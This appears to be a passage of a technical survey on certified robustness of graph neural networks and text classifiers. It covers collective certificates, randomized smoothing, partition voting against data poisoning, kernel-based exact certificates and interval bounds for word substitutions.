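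## Certifying many nodes against one shared attack

A node classifier labels all the nodes of a graph at once, but the certificates described so far check its predictions one at a time. If they certify 60% of the nodes against ten attribute flips, at least 60% of the predictions survive any attack of that size. The true share may be much higher, because each of the other nodes may need a different set of flips to change its class, and an attacker has to choose one set for the whole graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first certificate that uses this restriction. It gives a lower bound on the number of predictions that survive any single attack within a shared budget.

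### Why a shared graph is not enough

The quantity to bound is

the minimum, over all G̃ in B(G), of the number of nodes with the same prediction on G̃ as on G.

Node-by-node counting takes the minimum for each node separately and adds up the results, so it allows a different altered graph for every node. The sum never exceeds the true minimum for one shared altered graph, so the count is valid but often far too low.

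*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that requiring the attacker to use one altered graph against all nodes does not by itself increase the number of nodes certified. Suppose six nodes each have a certificate for any two changes, wherever they occur. Any set of three changes exceeds all six certificates, so the joint count is zero, the same as when each node is certified separately. A higher joint count requires knowing which parts of the graph each prediction depends on.

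### Receptive fields

A node's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence its prediction. In a two-layer GCN with fixed edges, it consists of the attributes of all nodes within two steps. An attacker who flips words elsewhere uses up budget without affecting that node's prediction.

If the attacker can also change edges, the receptive field has to include everything that could influence the node in any permitted graph. Removing edges only breaks paths, so it adds no attributes to the receptive field.

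Smoothing can enlarge a node's receptive field if the noise adds random edges. Any two nodes would then be linked in some of the noisy copies of the graph, so each majority vote would depend slightly on the whole graph. Random attribute flips don't change the edges, so the vote depends on the same nodes as a single run of the network.

### Spending one budget across the graph

The joint calculation needs only a short summary of each node's own certificate. With one kind of change, the summary is p_n, the smallest number of changes that the certificate for node n does not cover. With two kinds, it is a list of the smallest combinations that the certificate does not cover. For example, a certificate might fail at three deletions, at one deletion plus one addition, or at two additions. To change the node's prediction, the attacker must reach at least one of these combinations inside its receptive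 field. Any sound certificate can supply such a list, and Chen and colleagues use the results of their polyhedra method.

For attribute flips of one kind, let b_m be the number of flips at node m and N(n) the receptive field of node n. The variable t_n is 1 if the prediction for n survives and 0 if it may change. The worst attack is the solution of an integer program:

minimise Σₙ tₙ, subject to

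Σ b_m over all m in N(n) ≥ p_n(1 − t_n) for every n,

Σ b_m over all m ≤ Q, and b_m ≤ q for every m.

The first condition allows t_n = 0 only if the attacker has made at least p_n flips in the receptive field of n. The other conditions impose the global and local budgets.

Suppose six nodes depend on two separate neighbourhoods, three nodes on each, and p_n = 3 for all of them. With a global budget of four flips, certifying each node separately guarantees none of the predictions, because three flips in either neighbourhood could change the predictions there. Changing predictions in both neighbourhoods would take at least six flips, so the joint certificate guarantees that at least three of the six predictions survive.

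Overlapping neighbourhoods help the attacker. If both neighbourhoods contain the same article, three flips there count against all six nodes, and the guarantee disappears. A local budget of one flip per article restores the guarantee, because the attacker can use the shared article only once and then needs two more flips in each neighbourhood, for a total of five.

The integer program is still pessimistic. It counts a prediction as lost once its certificate fails, even if no attack of that size can change the prediction. It also treats flips that harm one node as harming every other node whose receptive field contains them, although a word that pushes the prediction for one article towards the wrong class may support the correct class for its neighbour.

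### The linear relaxation

Integer programs can take a very long time to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues also allow fractional values of b and t. The resulting linear program can be solved quickly, and its count is still a valid guarantee.

In the example with separate neighbourhoods and four flips, the attacker can spend three flips on the first neighbourhood and one on the second. The relaxation counts the first three predictions as lost and each of the others as one third lost. The losses add up to four, so the relaxation guarantees two survivors instead of three. With a budget of 2, it guarantees only four survivors, although the nodes' own certificates certify all six. A defender can compute the number of guaranteed survivors both ways and use the higher one.

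### Results on Citeseer

With random attribute flipping as the single-node certificate, the average certifiable radius on Citeseer rose from 7.18 deletions to 351.73.

These budgets apply to the whole graph. The largest connected part of Citeseer, which later experiments use, has 2,110 articles, so 352 deletions amount to about one word for every six articles. A node-by-node certificate must cover the case where all 352 fall in one neighbourhood. The joint certificate also covers that attack, but treats as lost only the predictions that depend on that neighbourhood.

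The size of the increase also depends on the definition of the average, which *Collective Robustness Certificates* describes as weighting each budget by the drop in the certified share between that budget and the next. Large budgets that only a few predictions withstand can therefore raise the average considerably. For example, if a tenth of the predictions withstand any attack with 3,000 deletions, that alone adds at least 300. The increase from 7 to 352 does not mean that a typical prediction withstands fifty times as many flips, and no individual prediction becomes more robust.

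The joint certificate gives the number of predictions that survive, but not which ones. In the example, the attacker chooses which three of the six survive. A defender who wants to abstain on uncertified predictions therefore still needs a certificate for each node. The joint count is useful when the total matters, for instance when a platform estimates the share of fraudulent accounts and wants to know how far an attacker could distort it. The defender can also restrict the count to chosen nodes. Counting only correctly classified nodes gives the certified accuracy, and counting a single node gives that node's ordinary certificate.

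### Why added edges remove the advantage

If the attacker can add edges freely, a single new edge can bring any node within one step of the target. Every node's receptive field has to cover every permitted graph, so it grows to include the whole graph, and the sum on the left of the first condition becomes the same for all nodes. In the six-node example, three changes anywhere would count against all six predictions, and the joint certificate would again certify none with a budget of 4.

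This is much too pessimistic, because each added edge uses budget and brings only one part of the graph within reach. But the 2021 method fixes the receptive fields before it searches for the worst attack. If they depended on the attack, the program would have to multiply edge variables by variables for other changes and would no longer be linear.

### Models that depend on the whole graph

Some networks have large receptive fields even when the edges are fixed. APPNP spreads scores over the graph by PageRank, and a node's receptive field in a six-layer GCN covers most or all of Citeseer. Distant nodes usually have little influence in these networks, but a receptive field includes every node that can affect the prediction, however slightly.

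*Localized Randomized Smoothing* therefore replaces the field with weights. It divides the graph into clusters and adds different noise for each cluster whose nodes it classifies. Nearby attributes receive little noise, which preserves accuracy, and distant ones receive more, which makes the prediction less sensitive to changes there. Each node's certificate then has the form

Σ w_m b_m < η,

where w_m is the weight of a flip at node m and η is the total that the prediction can withstand. The joint program uses this sum instead of the count of flips in the receptive field. With weights of only 0 and 1, it gives the 2021 certificate as a special case.

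Suppose η = 3 in the six-node example, and flips in the other neighbourhood also count, with a weight of 0.25. The attacker still needs six flips to threaten all six predictions, so three survive a budget of 4. With a weight of 0.5, two flips in each neighbourhood are enough, since 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and none of the six is guaranteed to survive that budget.

Existing smoothing certificates for binary data were too slow for many different flip probabilities. Schuchardt and colleagues derived a faster one that averages the probabilities the network gives to the predicted class, instead of counting votes. If μ is the average and v the variance, a flip at an attribute with noise probability θ has the weight

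w = log[(1 − θ)²/θ + θ²/(1 − θ)], and η = log[1 + (μ − ½)²/v].

For μ = 0.9 and v = 0.01, η is about 2.83. A flip has a weight of 2.09 for attributes with little noise (θ = 0.1) but only 0.15 for those with more noise (θ = 0.4). The prediction therefore withstands one flip of the first kind or 18 of the second.

On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues divided the graph into five clusters and smoothed APPNP with half a million samples in total. For deleted attributes, the average certified radius was up to three times that of ordinary smoothing, and accuracy was up to seven percentage points higher. Part of the gain came from the new single-node certificate, which on its own beat the older one for up to 15 deletions. The joint program further increased certified accuracy for five or more deletions.

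The results elsewhere were weaker. On Cora-ML, radii for deletions were at least 50% larger, but accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower. Ordinary smoothing reached larger radii for added attributes on Cora-ML, and on Citeseer with a six-layer GCN. The new single-node certificate is weak for additions when the noise rarely adds words, and the joint program could not make up for this.

Localized smoothing also has to divide its samples among the clusters. In a test on labelling pixels in photographs, most of its advantage disappeared when ordinary smoothing used the same total number of samples.

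### Injected nodes

An attacker on a social network may find it easier to create new accounts than to alter existing ones. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a joint certificate for this case in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*. The attacker adds up to ρ nodes, each with arbitrary attributes and at most τ edges, after the graph neural network has finished training.

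The certificate builds on *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which certifies one node at a time. To make each noisy copy of the graph, the defender deletes each edge with probability p_e and each node with probability p_n. As in message-interception smoothing, a prediction is safe if the probability that any injected message arrives is less than half the winning class's lead.

With p_e = 0.9 and p_n = 0.8, a message over one edge arrives in at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the copies, and a message over two edges in at most 0.04%. If a node's winning class leads by 60 percentage points, the attacker has to raise the probability that at least one message reaches the node to 30%. This takes 18 direct edges, since 1 − 0.98¹⁸ = 0.305. An attacker with 140 injected nodes can easily do this to any one target. But if each injected node has only four edges, the attacker has 560 edges in total, enough for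 about 31 such targets, ignoring messages over two edges.

The program optimizes over the injected edges, including those between injected nodes. A message over two of these edges arrives only if both exist, so the program contains products of variables and is NP-hard. Lai and colleagues relaxed it to a linear program in two ways. The standard relaxation introduces a new variable for every product. The tailored one tracks only how many injected neighbours each injected node has, so it needs far fewer variables.

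The table shows the certified shares on Citeseer for these noise levels and τ = 4. Each figure is an average over five random selections of 100 correctly classified nodes.

| Injected nodes | Node by node | Joint, standard relaxation | Joint, tailored relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

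The node-by-node method fails for all targets at once because 35 direct edges raise the probability of a message above one half, and no lead is large enough to certify a target beyond that point. With 20 injected nodes, the joint method does slightly worse because of its fractional variables, as in the six-node example. In a separate test with up to 12 injected nodes, the share certified by the tailored relaxation fell by about 5% as the number of injected nodes grew, while the integer program's share stayed nearly constant. Larger tests of the integer program would have taken too long, whereas the tailored relaxation took about a minute for 140 injected nodes, which is 6.6% of the graph. The node-by-node and joint methods use the same noisy copies, so a defender can run both with little extra computation.

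Strong noise also limits how much the network can learn from the graph. At these settings, a message from a real neighbour arrives in at most 2% of the copies too. A Citeseer node has between three and four neighbours on average, so it receives a message from at least one of them in only about 7% of the copies. A network that ignores edges is immune to injected nodes. Lai and colleagues excluded noise levels that made the smoothed network less accurate than such a network, so the method's practical value depends on how much more accurate the smoothed network is. The linear programs also apply only to two-layer networks, since longer paths lead to products of three or more variables.

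### Shared budgets for poisoned examples

The same idea applies when the attacker alters training examples. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that learn new classes from a few labelled examples and the classes' names, using CLIP, which matches images with text, and GraphCLIP, a similar model for graphs. Their joint certificate finds the worst way to divide a limited number of poisoned examples among many test inputs. With four poisoned examples on the image collection CIFAR-FS, it certified 94% accuracy, compared with 37% for FCert, an earlier certificate that checks each test input separately. Not all of this gap comes from dividing the poisoned examples among test inputs, because FCert does not use the class names and was already less accurate on clean data, at 88% compared with 98%.

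## Poisoned training data and votes over parts of a graph

An attacker who alters the data before training changes the neural network itself, and possibly every prediction it makes. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, give an example in which flipping one label in a small social network of karate club members lowers a GCN's accuracy by 50%. A proof against poisoning has to cover every neural network that training on the altered data could produce. Researchers have done this either by training many networks on separate parts of the data and letting them vote, or by studying networks so wide that a formula describes the result of training.

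### One poisoned item, one vote

Levine and Feizi developed the voting method for images in 2021. A hash function, which turns data into a random-looking but reproducible number, assigns each training item to one of k parts. A separate network trains on each part, and the prediction is the majority vote of the k networks. An attacker who changes one item changes one part, so at most one network can vote differently. Training has to be reproducible, with fixed random seeds, so that the networks trained on unchanged parts vote exactly as before.

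Suppose 80 networks vote, with 52 votes for class A, 20 for class B and 8 for other classes. Each poisoned item can at worst move one vote from A to B, which narrows the gap of 32 by two. After 16 changes the result is 36 to 36. If ties go to A, the prediction withstands 16 changes, and if they go to B, it withstands 15. In general, a class c with n_c votes withstands

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

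changes. The maximum is over all rival classes c′, t_c′ is 1 if a tie would go to c′ and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Even a unanimous vote withstands no more than k/2 changes, so a strong certificate needs many parts. The defender counts all k votes instead of sampling them, so the guarantee holds with certainty, unlike those from random edge flipping.

The nodes of a graph are linked, but Gosch and colleagues proved in 2026 that the bound still applies if changing one item cannot affect which parts the other items go into. Their hash assigns each label to a part based on its node's attributes, and each edge based on the attributes of the two nodes it connects. They assume that these attributes are clean. Flipping a label then leaves it in the same part, and adding or deleting an edge changes only one part. Redirecting an edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an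 addition.

### Dividing the graph at test time

The vote also works against evasion attacks. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the graph to be classified into T parts and runs the same trained network on each. It assumes an attacker who knows the graph and all the network's parameters, and who can add or delete edges and nodes and rewrite attributes in any combination.

The graph can be divided in two ways. The edge-centric version assigns each edge to one part and keeps all nodes in every part. A new node with three edges therefore has edges in at most three parts. It sends no messages in the others, so it can spoil at most three votes. This protects poorly against new nodes with hundreds of edges. The node-centric version therefore splits each edge into two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. Each node then sends messages in only one part, so a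 new node can spoil only one vote, however many edges it has.

Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification at 200 changes, and about 60% for graph classification at 10 changes. Dividing each of the four node-classification graphs lowered a GCN's accuracy by at most five percentage points. Certifying the test nodes of PubMed took 45 seconds, compared with almost 17 hours for *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*. Dividing a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products into 80 parts lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

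However, a vote needs at least 400 parts to withstand 200 changes. On Cora-ML, each part would then contain about 21 edges for almost 3,000 articles. Nearly all articles in each part would have no edges, and the network would classify them by their words alone.

This makes a gap in the proof more serious. The proof shows that an isolated node cannot influence other nodes, but the target's own attributes appear in every part, so an attacker who rewrites them can change all the votes at once. Li and Wang's main example is a fake account whose owner edits its profile to avoid detection. The certificate does not cover that edit when the account is the node being classified. Li and Wang also warn that the certificate may be weak if the network was poisoned, since poisoning can narrow the gap between the two leading classes.

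### Dividing the training graph

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to attacks on the training graph. Its certificate, PGNNCert, divides the training graph into S parts and trains one network on each. At test time it divides the graph in the same way, and each network votes on its own part. The attacker knows the whole training graph and can change edges, nodes and attributes, but not labels.

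Li and colleagues report certificates for up to 25 changes in node classification and 30 in graph classification when each graph is split into 50 to 60 parts. On Cora-ML, their method's accuracy was 68% without an attack, compared with 73% for an ordinary GCN, and its certified accuracy at 25 changes was 58.8%. On a collection of protein graphs, the edge-centric version's certified accuracy against five changed edges was 51.8%, compared with 20.5% for bagging, an older method in which each network trains on a random sample of whole graphs.

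In node classification with the node-centric division, a limit of 25 covers 25 new nodes but only 12 changed links. A changed link alters the outgoing edges of both its ends, which usually lie in different parts, so two networks train on altered data. At test time the same link can affect only one vote for any given target, so AGNNCert counts it once.

Gosch and colleagues add that PGNNCert's protection against altered attributes works only for graph classification. In node classification, every node is in every part, so an attacker who rewrites the words of one labelled article alters the training data of all S networks.

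### A network that ignores edges

Gosch and colleagues consider a certificate for changed edges trivial unless its certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of a network that ignores edges and classifies each article by its words alone. They measured these accuracies without any attack and without dividing the graph into parts.

| Graph | Edge-blind network | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
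| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On Citeseer, the network that ignores edges was more accurate than the GCN, so the GCN would fail the test even if every one of its predictions were certified. The best smoothed networks in the study of adversarial training had certified accuracies of about 70% on Citeseer, roughly the same as the accuracy of the network that ignores edges, although the two studies used different test nodes.

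Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on its own data splits, using the node-centric division with 60 parts. On every graph, PGNNCert had lower certified accuracy against changed edges than the network that ignores edges. Li and colleagues compare PGNNCert with other certificates but not with this baseline.

PGNNCert covers more than changed edges, but it does not allow the attacker to add or delete labelled nodes, and its proof fails if the attacker rewrites their attributes. A network that ignores edges and is trained only on labelled nodes is unaffected by any other change to the training graph. For node classification, a defender would therefore do better to discard the edges than to use PGNNCert in this form.

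### Too few labels and edges

Image datasets are large enough to divide into many parts. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 parts gets 50. With this division, Levine and Feizi's method certified 50% accuracy against 392 flipped labels.

Graphs have far fewer labels. Gosch and colleagues calculate that if 40% of Cora-ML's articles have labels, dividing them into 281 parts leaves about four labels in each, so a typical network would have no example of at least three of the seven classes. In their experiments, where 30% of the articles had labels, a vote of GCNs trained on 80 parts, with about ten labels each, was close to 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20%.

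As the number of parts grows, edges run out even sooner. On Cora-ML, the vote is less accurate than the network that ignores edges once there are more than about 30 parts, and nodes have almost no neighbours left once there are more than 50.

### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

Gosch and colleagues' solution, ST-GPA, fills in the missing data within each part. Against flipped labels, it first uses label propagation to spread the part's few labels through the graph. It repeatedly updates a table S of class scores, with one row per node:

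S ← αÃS + (1 − α)Y.

Y contains the part's known labels, and Ã is the adjacency matrix scaled by the nodes' degrees. With α = 0.9, each node takes most of its score from its neighbours, while the second term adds the original labels back at each step. The 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class then receive that class as a pseudo-label. A GCN trained on the real labels and pseudo-labels adds its most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels, and a final network trains on all of these labels.

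The order matters because a GCN trained on ten labels makes poor predictions. Label propagation needs no training and can use all the edges, which the attacker cannot change in this setting. On Cora-ML, between 50 and 200 pseudo-labels per class worked best. With ten or fewer, the final network had too little to learn from, and with 600 or more, too many of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

To defend against changed edges, ST-GPA trains a GCN on the few edges in each part, then links pairs of nodes that this GCN confidently assigns to the same class. A second GCN trains on the enlarged graph and votes. Each part usually receives many more synthetic edges than the original graph had real ones, up to 20 times as many in most experiments. To defend against both kinds of poisoning, ST-GPA divides both the labels and the edges, then adds synthetic edges before adding pseudo-labels.

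The certificate remains valid because each part's additions depend only on that part and on data assumed to be clean. If the pseudo-labels came from one network trained on all the labels, a single flipped label could affect every part.

These additions restored accuracy to around 80% with label division, 76% with edge division and 67% with both. GCN, GAT and APPNP all benefited. ST-GPA could use 800 parts for changed edges, which allows certificates for up to 400 changes, and its certified accuracy exceeded that of the edge-blind network. On a version of Cora-ML with only two classes, it certified 66.5% accuracy when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. The joint certificate was much weaker on small graphs, which allowed only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions withstood even one change.

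The real edges may contribute little to the success against changed edges. With 800 parts on Cora-ML, each part has about ten real edges and may have more than 100,000 synthetic ones, chosen mainly from attributes and labels. Gosch and colleagues did not test a network that receives synthetic edges but no real ones. Such a network would also be immune to changed edges, and it would be a stronger baseline than the plain edge-blind network.

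Both additions also assume that linked nodes tend to share a class. On artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. On graphs where neighbours usually differ, label propagation spreads the wrong labels, so the method would need other ways to fill in the parts.

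Synthetic edges also make the method slow on large graphs. With as many synthetic edges as real ones, each part took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 67.8 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. At that rate, 800 parts would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on ogbn-arxiv, and the method usually adds many more synthetic edges than this. The certificate for flipped labels needs no synthetic edges and did scale to ogbn-arxiv.

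It is unclear how many changes the vote actually withstands. Gosch and colleagues computed edges that would harm a single GCN and added them to the graph before dividing it into parts. The added edges hardly reduced the vote's accuracy, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack was not adapted to the vote. An adaptive attack would have to model the training of hundreds of networks, and nobody has yet found a practical way to do that.

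### When a formula describes training

The bound on votes assumes that one poisoned item can completely change a network's answer. Finding the item's actual effect requires solving two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the poisoned data that does the most damage to the trained network, and the inner problem is to find the network that minimises the training loss on that data. For ordinary neural networks, the inner problem is too complicated to solve exactly.

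As a network's layers grow wider, training changes each weight less, and the network behaves more like a model that is linear in its weights. The neural tangent kernel describes this linear model. For nodes i and j, the kernel value Q_ij is the inner product of the gradients of their outputs with respect to the weights, averaged over random starting weights. When Q_ij is large, a training step on node i also changes the output for node j a lot.

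With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that uses this kernel. If the m labelled nodes have labels y_i of +1 or −1, the predicted class of node t is the sign of

p_t = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q_ti.

Each labelled node thus votes for its own class, with a weight that depends on its kernel value with t and on a number α_i between 0 and a constant C. Training sets α_i to 0 if the node's margin is above 1 and to C if the margin is below 1. If the margin is exactly 1, α_i can be anything from 0 to C. A few 0–1 variables can express these three cases, so the attacker's choice and the training that follows can be written as a single integer program.

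The proof is exact for the support vector machine and for the infinitely wide network. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs may differ from theirs by something on the order of ln w/√w, with a probability of error that shrinks as w grows. This quantity falls only fivefold when w rises from 100 to 10,000. The GCNs in Gosch and colleagues' experiments with ST-GPA had eight hidden units, far from the infinite limit. A defender who wants a definite guarantee could use the support vector machine as the classifier.

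### Poisoned attributes and backdoors

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to altered node attributes. The attacker controls some nodes and can shift each one's attributes by a limited amount. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also alter the node to be classified. Here the attributes are continuous numbers that a language model computes from each article's abstract, so small shifts are possible.

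Altered attributes change the kernel values, so the certificate, called QPCert, computes a lower and an upper limit for each value and allows any number in between. This makes the problem linear apart from its 0–1 variables, but the certificate is no longer exact, because some combinations of allowed values may be impossible for any single attack to produce. In comparisons with actual attacks, the bound was tight for small attribute changes and looser for large ones.

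The experiments used two-class versions of Cora-ML and Wiki-CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, with ten labelled nodes per class, and also the full Cora-ML. When the attacker could alter labelled nodes, even all of them, every graph network had a higher certified accuracy than the edge-blind network. When the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, the edge-blind network was immune because it never used them in training, but nearly all the graph networks still did better than it for shifts of up to 0.1 on the two-class Cora-ML.

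On artificial graphs, denser connections raised certified accuracy against small shifts but lowered it against large ones. GIN and GraphSAGE, which add up the neighbours' data instead of averaging it, had the lowest certified accuracies of the graph networks. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between networks may be due to the looseness of the bound.

### Flipped labels

Flipping labels does not change the kernel, so no such relaxation is needed. Each label is either +1 or −1, so linear inequalities can express its product with α_i exactly, just as they expressed the product of an edge variable and a hidden value in the exact search over edges. Sabanayagam and colleagues developed LabelCert, the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks.

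The tests used two-class Cora-ML with 20 labels, where flipping 5% means changing one label. Certified accuracy against one flip was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the network that ignores edges. No network was the most robust on every graph. Replacing the GCN's ReLU with a linear function made the GCN at least as robust. Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which pass data around a layer, did not improve robustness.

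LabelCert can also certify predictions jointly, which suits poisoning because an attacker usually alters the training data only once. With four flipped labels on the two-class Cora-ML, the separate certificates covered no predictions for any graph network, but the joint certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay unchanged.

The joint results also showed an unexpected plateau. For APPNP, the second flip lowered the guaranteed share by 27.2 percentage points, while the fifth lowered it by only 0.8. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus for many other networks and graphs but could not explain them. One possible reason is that there are only two classes. Flips that push all predictions towards one class can change only the nodes that the network assigned to the other, perhaps half of them. To change the rest, an attack would also have to push some nodes in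 the opposite direction.

The integer program has three 0–1 variables per label, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Gosch and colleagues' 2026 comparison, LabelCert can handle at most 100 to 200 labels. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, LabelCert certified 68.7% accuracy against 5% label flips and 32.6% against 10%, close to ST-GPA's 66.5% and 36.2%. ST-GPA can do better at 10% even though LabelCert is exact, because the two methods certify different classifiers.

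### Larger datasets

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found a case that needs no integer program. If C is small enough that

C × Σⱼ |Q_ij| ≤ 1 for every labelled node i,

no node can reach a margin above 1, whatever the labels are. Training then sets every α_i to C, and the prediction is simply the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q_ti. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the worst attack flips the largest terms in favour of the prediction first.

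For example, suppose five labels contribute 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and −1.5, which add up to 7. Flipping the first label lowers the sum to 1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4. The prediction therefore withstands one flip but not two. With more than two classes the calculation is more complicated but still efficient.

This method, ScaLabelCert, handled all 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10. It certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the total), while Levine and Feizi's vote certified none beyond 500. The small C makes each label less influential, which improves robustness but can reduce accuracy.

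Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined the exact certificates with voting. Suppose ten networks vote 6 to 4, ties go to the leading class, and changing any one network's vote takes at least 40 flips. An attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 80 flips, so the prediction withstands 79. The ordinary bound certifies only one. In general, an efficient algorithm finds the set of votes that would change the prediction with the fewest flips.

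With ten parts and one type of wide network, this method certified half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against at least 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several tests, a single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote of networks of the same kind.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only images. Using fewer parts could help even more with graphs, since each part would keep more of the scarce labels. The exact certificates would have to be extended before they could cover changed edges, because a graph network's kernel depends on the edges.

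## Word substitutions: interval bounds and training with them

Attackers often try to mislead a text classifier by replacing words with synonyms, ideally without changing the text's meaning. Two papers from the same 2019 conference adapted interval bound propagation to this attack. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word in the text. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, let the attacker replace only a few words or a few single characters. The bounds certified very little on ordinary networks, so both groups had to train networks to suit them.

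### Building a list of synonyms

Jia and colleagues started from the word lists that Alzantot and colleagues had used for an attack in 2018. Ordinary word vectors don't reliably identify synonyms, because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. The lists therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance.

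A second filter checks whether a candidate fits the context. A language model estimates the probability of the word together with the six words on either side. The candidate stays on the list only if substituting it lowers the natural log of this probability by at most 5, making the passage at most about 150 times less probable.

In the 2018 attack, the attacker could replace a word and then replace the replacement, so the meaning could drift far from the original. Jia and colleagues fix each word's list of substitutes from the original text and allow one replacement per position. The choice at one position then does not affect the options at another, which makes the set of permitted texts easy to describe. The set is still very large, with 10^31 permitted versions of the median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews.

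Jia and colleagues found that a simpler defence, giving all synonyms the same vector so that replacements have no effect, loses too much information. Each word must share a vector with its neighbours, and those neighbours with their own neighbours, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary end up with the same vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept only those with the same detailed part of speech. For character substitutions, they allowed one typing error per position, which replaced the character with one from a neighbouring key on an American keyboard.

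### A box around the synonyms

The network receives vectors, so the certificate needs limits on the vector at each position. Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the permitted words' vectors, which gives a box that contains all of them.

In the text "great film", the attacker may replace "great" with "fine" and "film" with "movie". A linear classifier computes the margin of "positive" over "negative" by adding all the coordinates of both word vectors and subtracting 3.

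| Word | Vector | Sum of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| great | (2, 1) | 3.0 |
| fine | (1, 1.8) | 2.8 |
| film | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 |
| movie | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.0 |

The original text has a margin of 3.0 + 1.1 − 3 = 1.1. The worst of the four possible texts is "fine movie", with a margin of 0.8, so the prediction is robust.

The box for the first word runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 1.8 in the second. Its lowest corner, (1, 1), combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great". No word has this vector, and no word has the vector (0.2, 0.2), which is the lowest corner of the second word's box. The two corners give a margin of 2.0 + 0.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the certificate fails.

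The result depends on the layer at which the box is drawn. If a layer first replaces each vector with the sum of its coordinates, the sum ranges from 2.8 to 3.0 for the first word and from 1.0 to 1.1 for the second. The lowest margin computed from these ranges is 0.8, which is the true minimum. Jia and colleagues use this effect when they train the word vectors.

### From the box to the class scores

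Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of network on film reviews. The simplest averages the word vectors and passes the average through two layers. The convolutional network (CNN) applies the same weights to each group of neighbouring words and averages the results. The interval rules for linear layers and ReLUs are enough to bound both.

The third kind, the LSTM, reads the words in order and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each one. It multiplies parts of the state by gates, which have values between 0 and 1 and control how much information passes through. Both factors can be uncertain, but the product's minimum and maximum can always be found by combining the factors' own limits, which takes four multiplications. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and a value between −1 and 2, the four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the product lies between −0.9 and 1.8. Jia and colleagues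 also derived limits for attention layers.

### Limiting the number of replacements

The box covers texts in which every word has changed, so its bounds are too pessimistic if the attacker can replace only three words. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. For one replacement, it is the smallest convex region containing the original text and every text with one changed word. For δ replacements, they move each of these altered texts δ times as far from the original. The enlarged region contains every text with up to δ replacements.

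In the example, "fine film" has a margin of 0.9 and "great movie" has a margin of 1.0, so the bound for one replacement is 0.9. For two replacements, doubling the effect of "fine" gives a bound of 1.1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The bound is below the true minimum of 0.8 because it counts the more harmful replacement twice.

The extreme values after the first layer are easy to find because they occur at the corners of the region. Huang and colleagues pass each corner through that layer, record each unit's lowest and highest values, and use ordinary intervals for the later layers.

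### Training the network and the word vectors

Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of two losses,

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss,

where the upper limit comes from the interval bounds and κ is a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the usual logistic loss is 0.29 at the original margin of 1.1 and 1.04 at the lowest margin in the box, −0.6. With κ = 0.8, the value they used for film reviews, the mixture is 0.89, and most of it comes from the bound.

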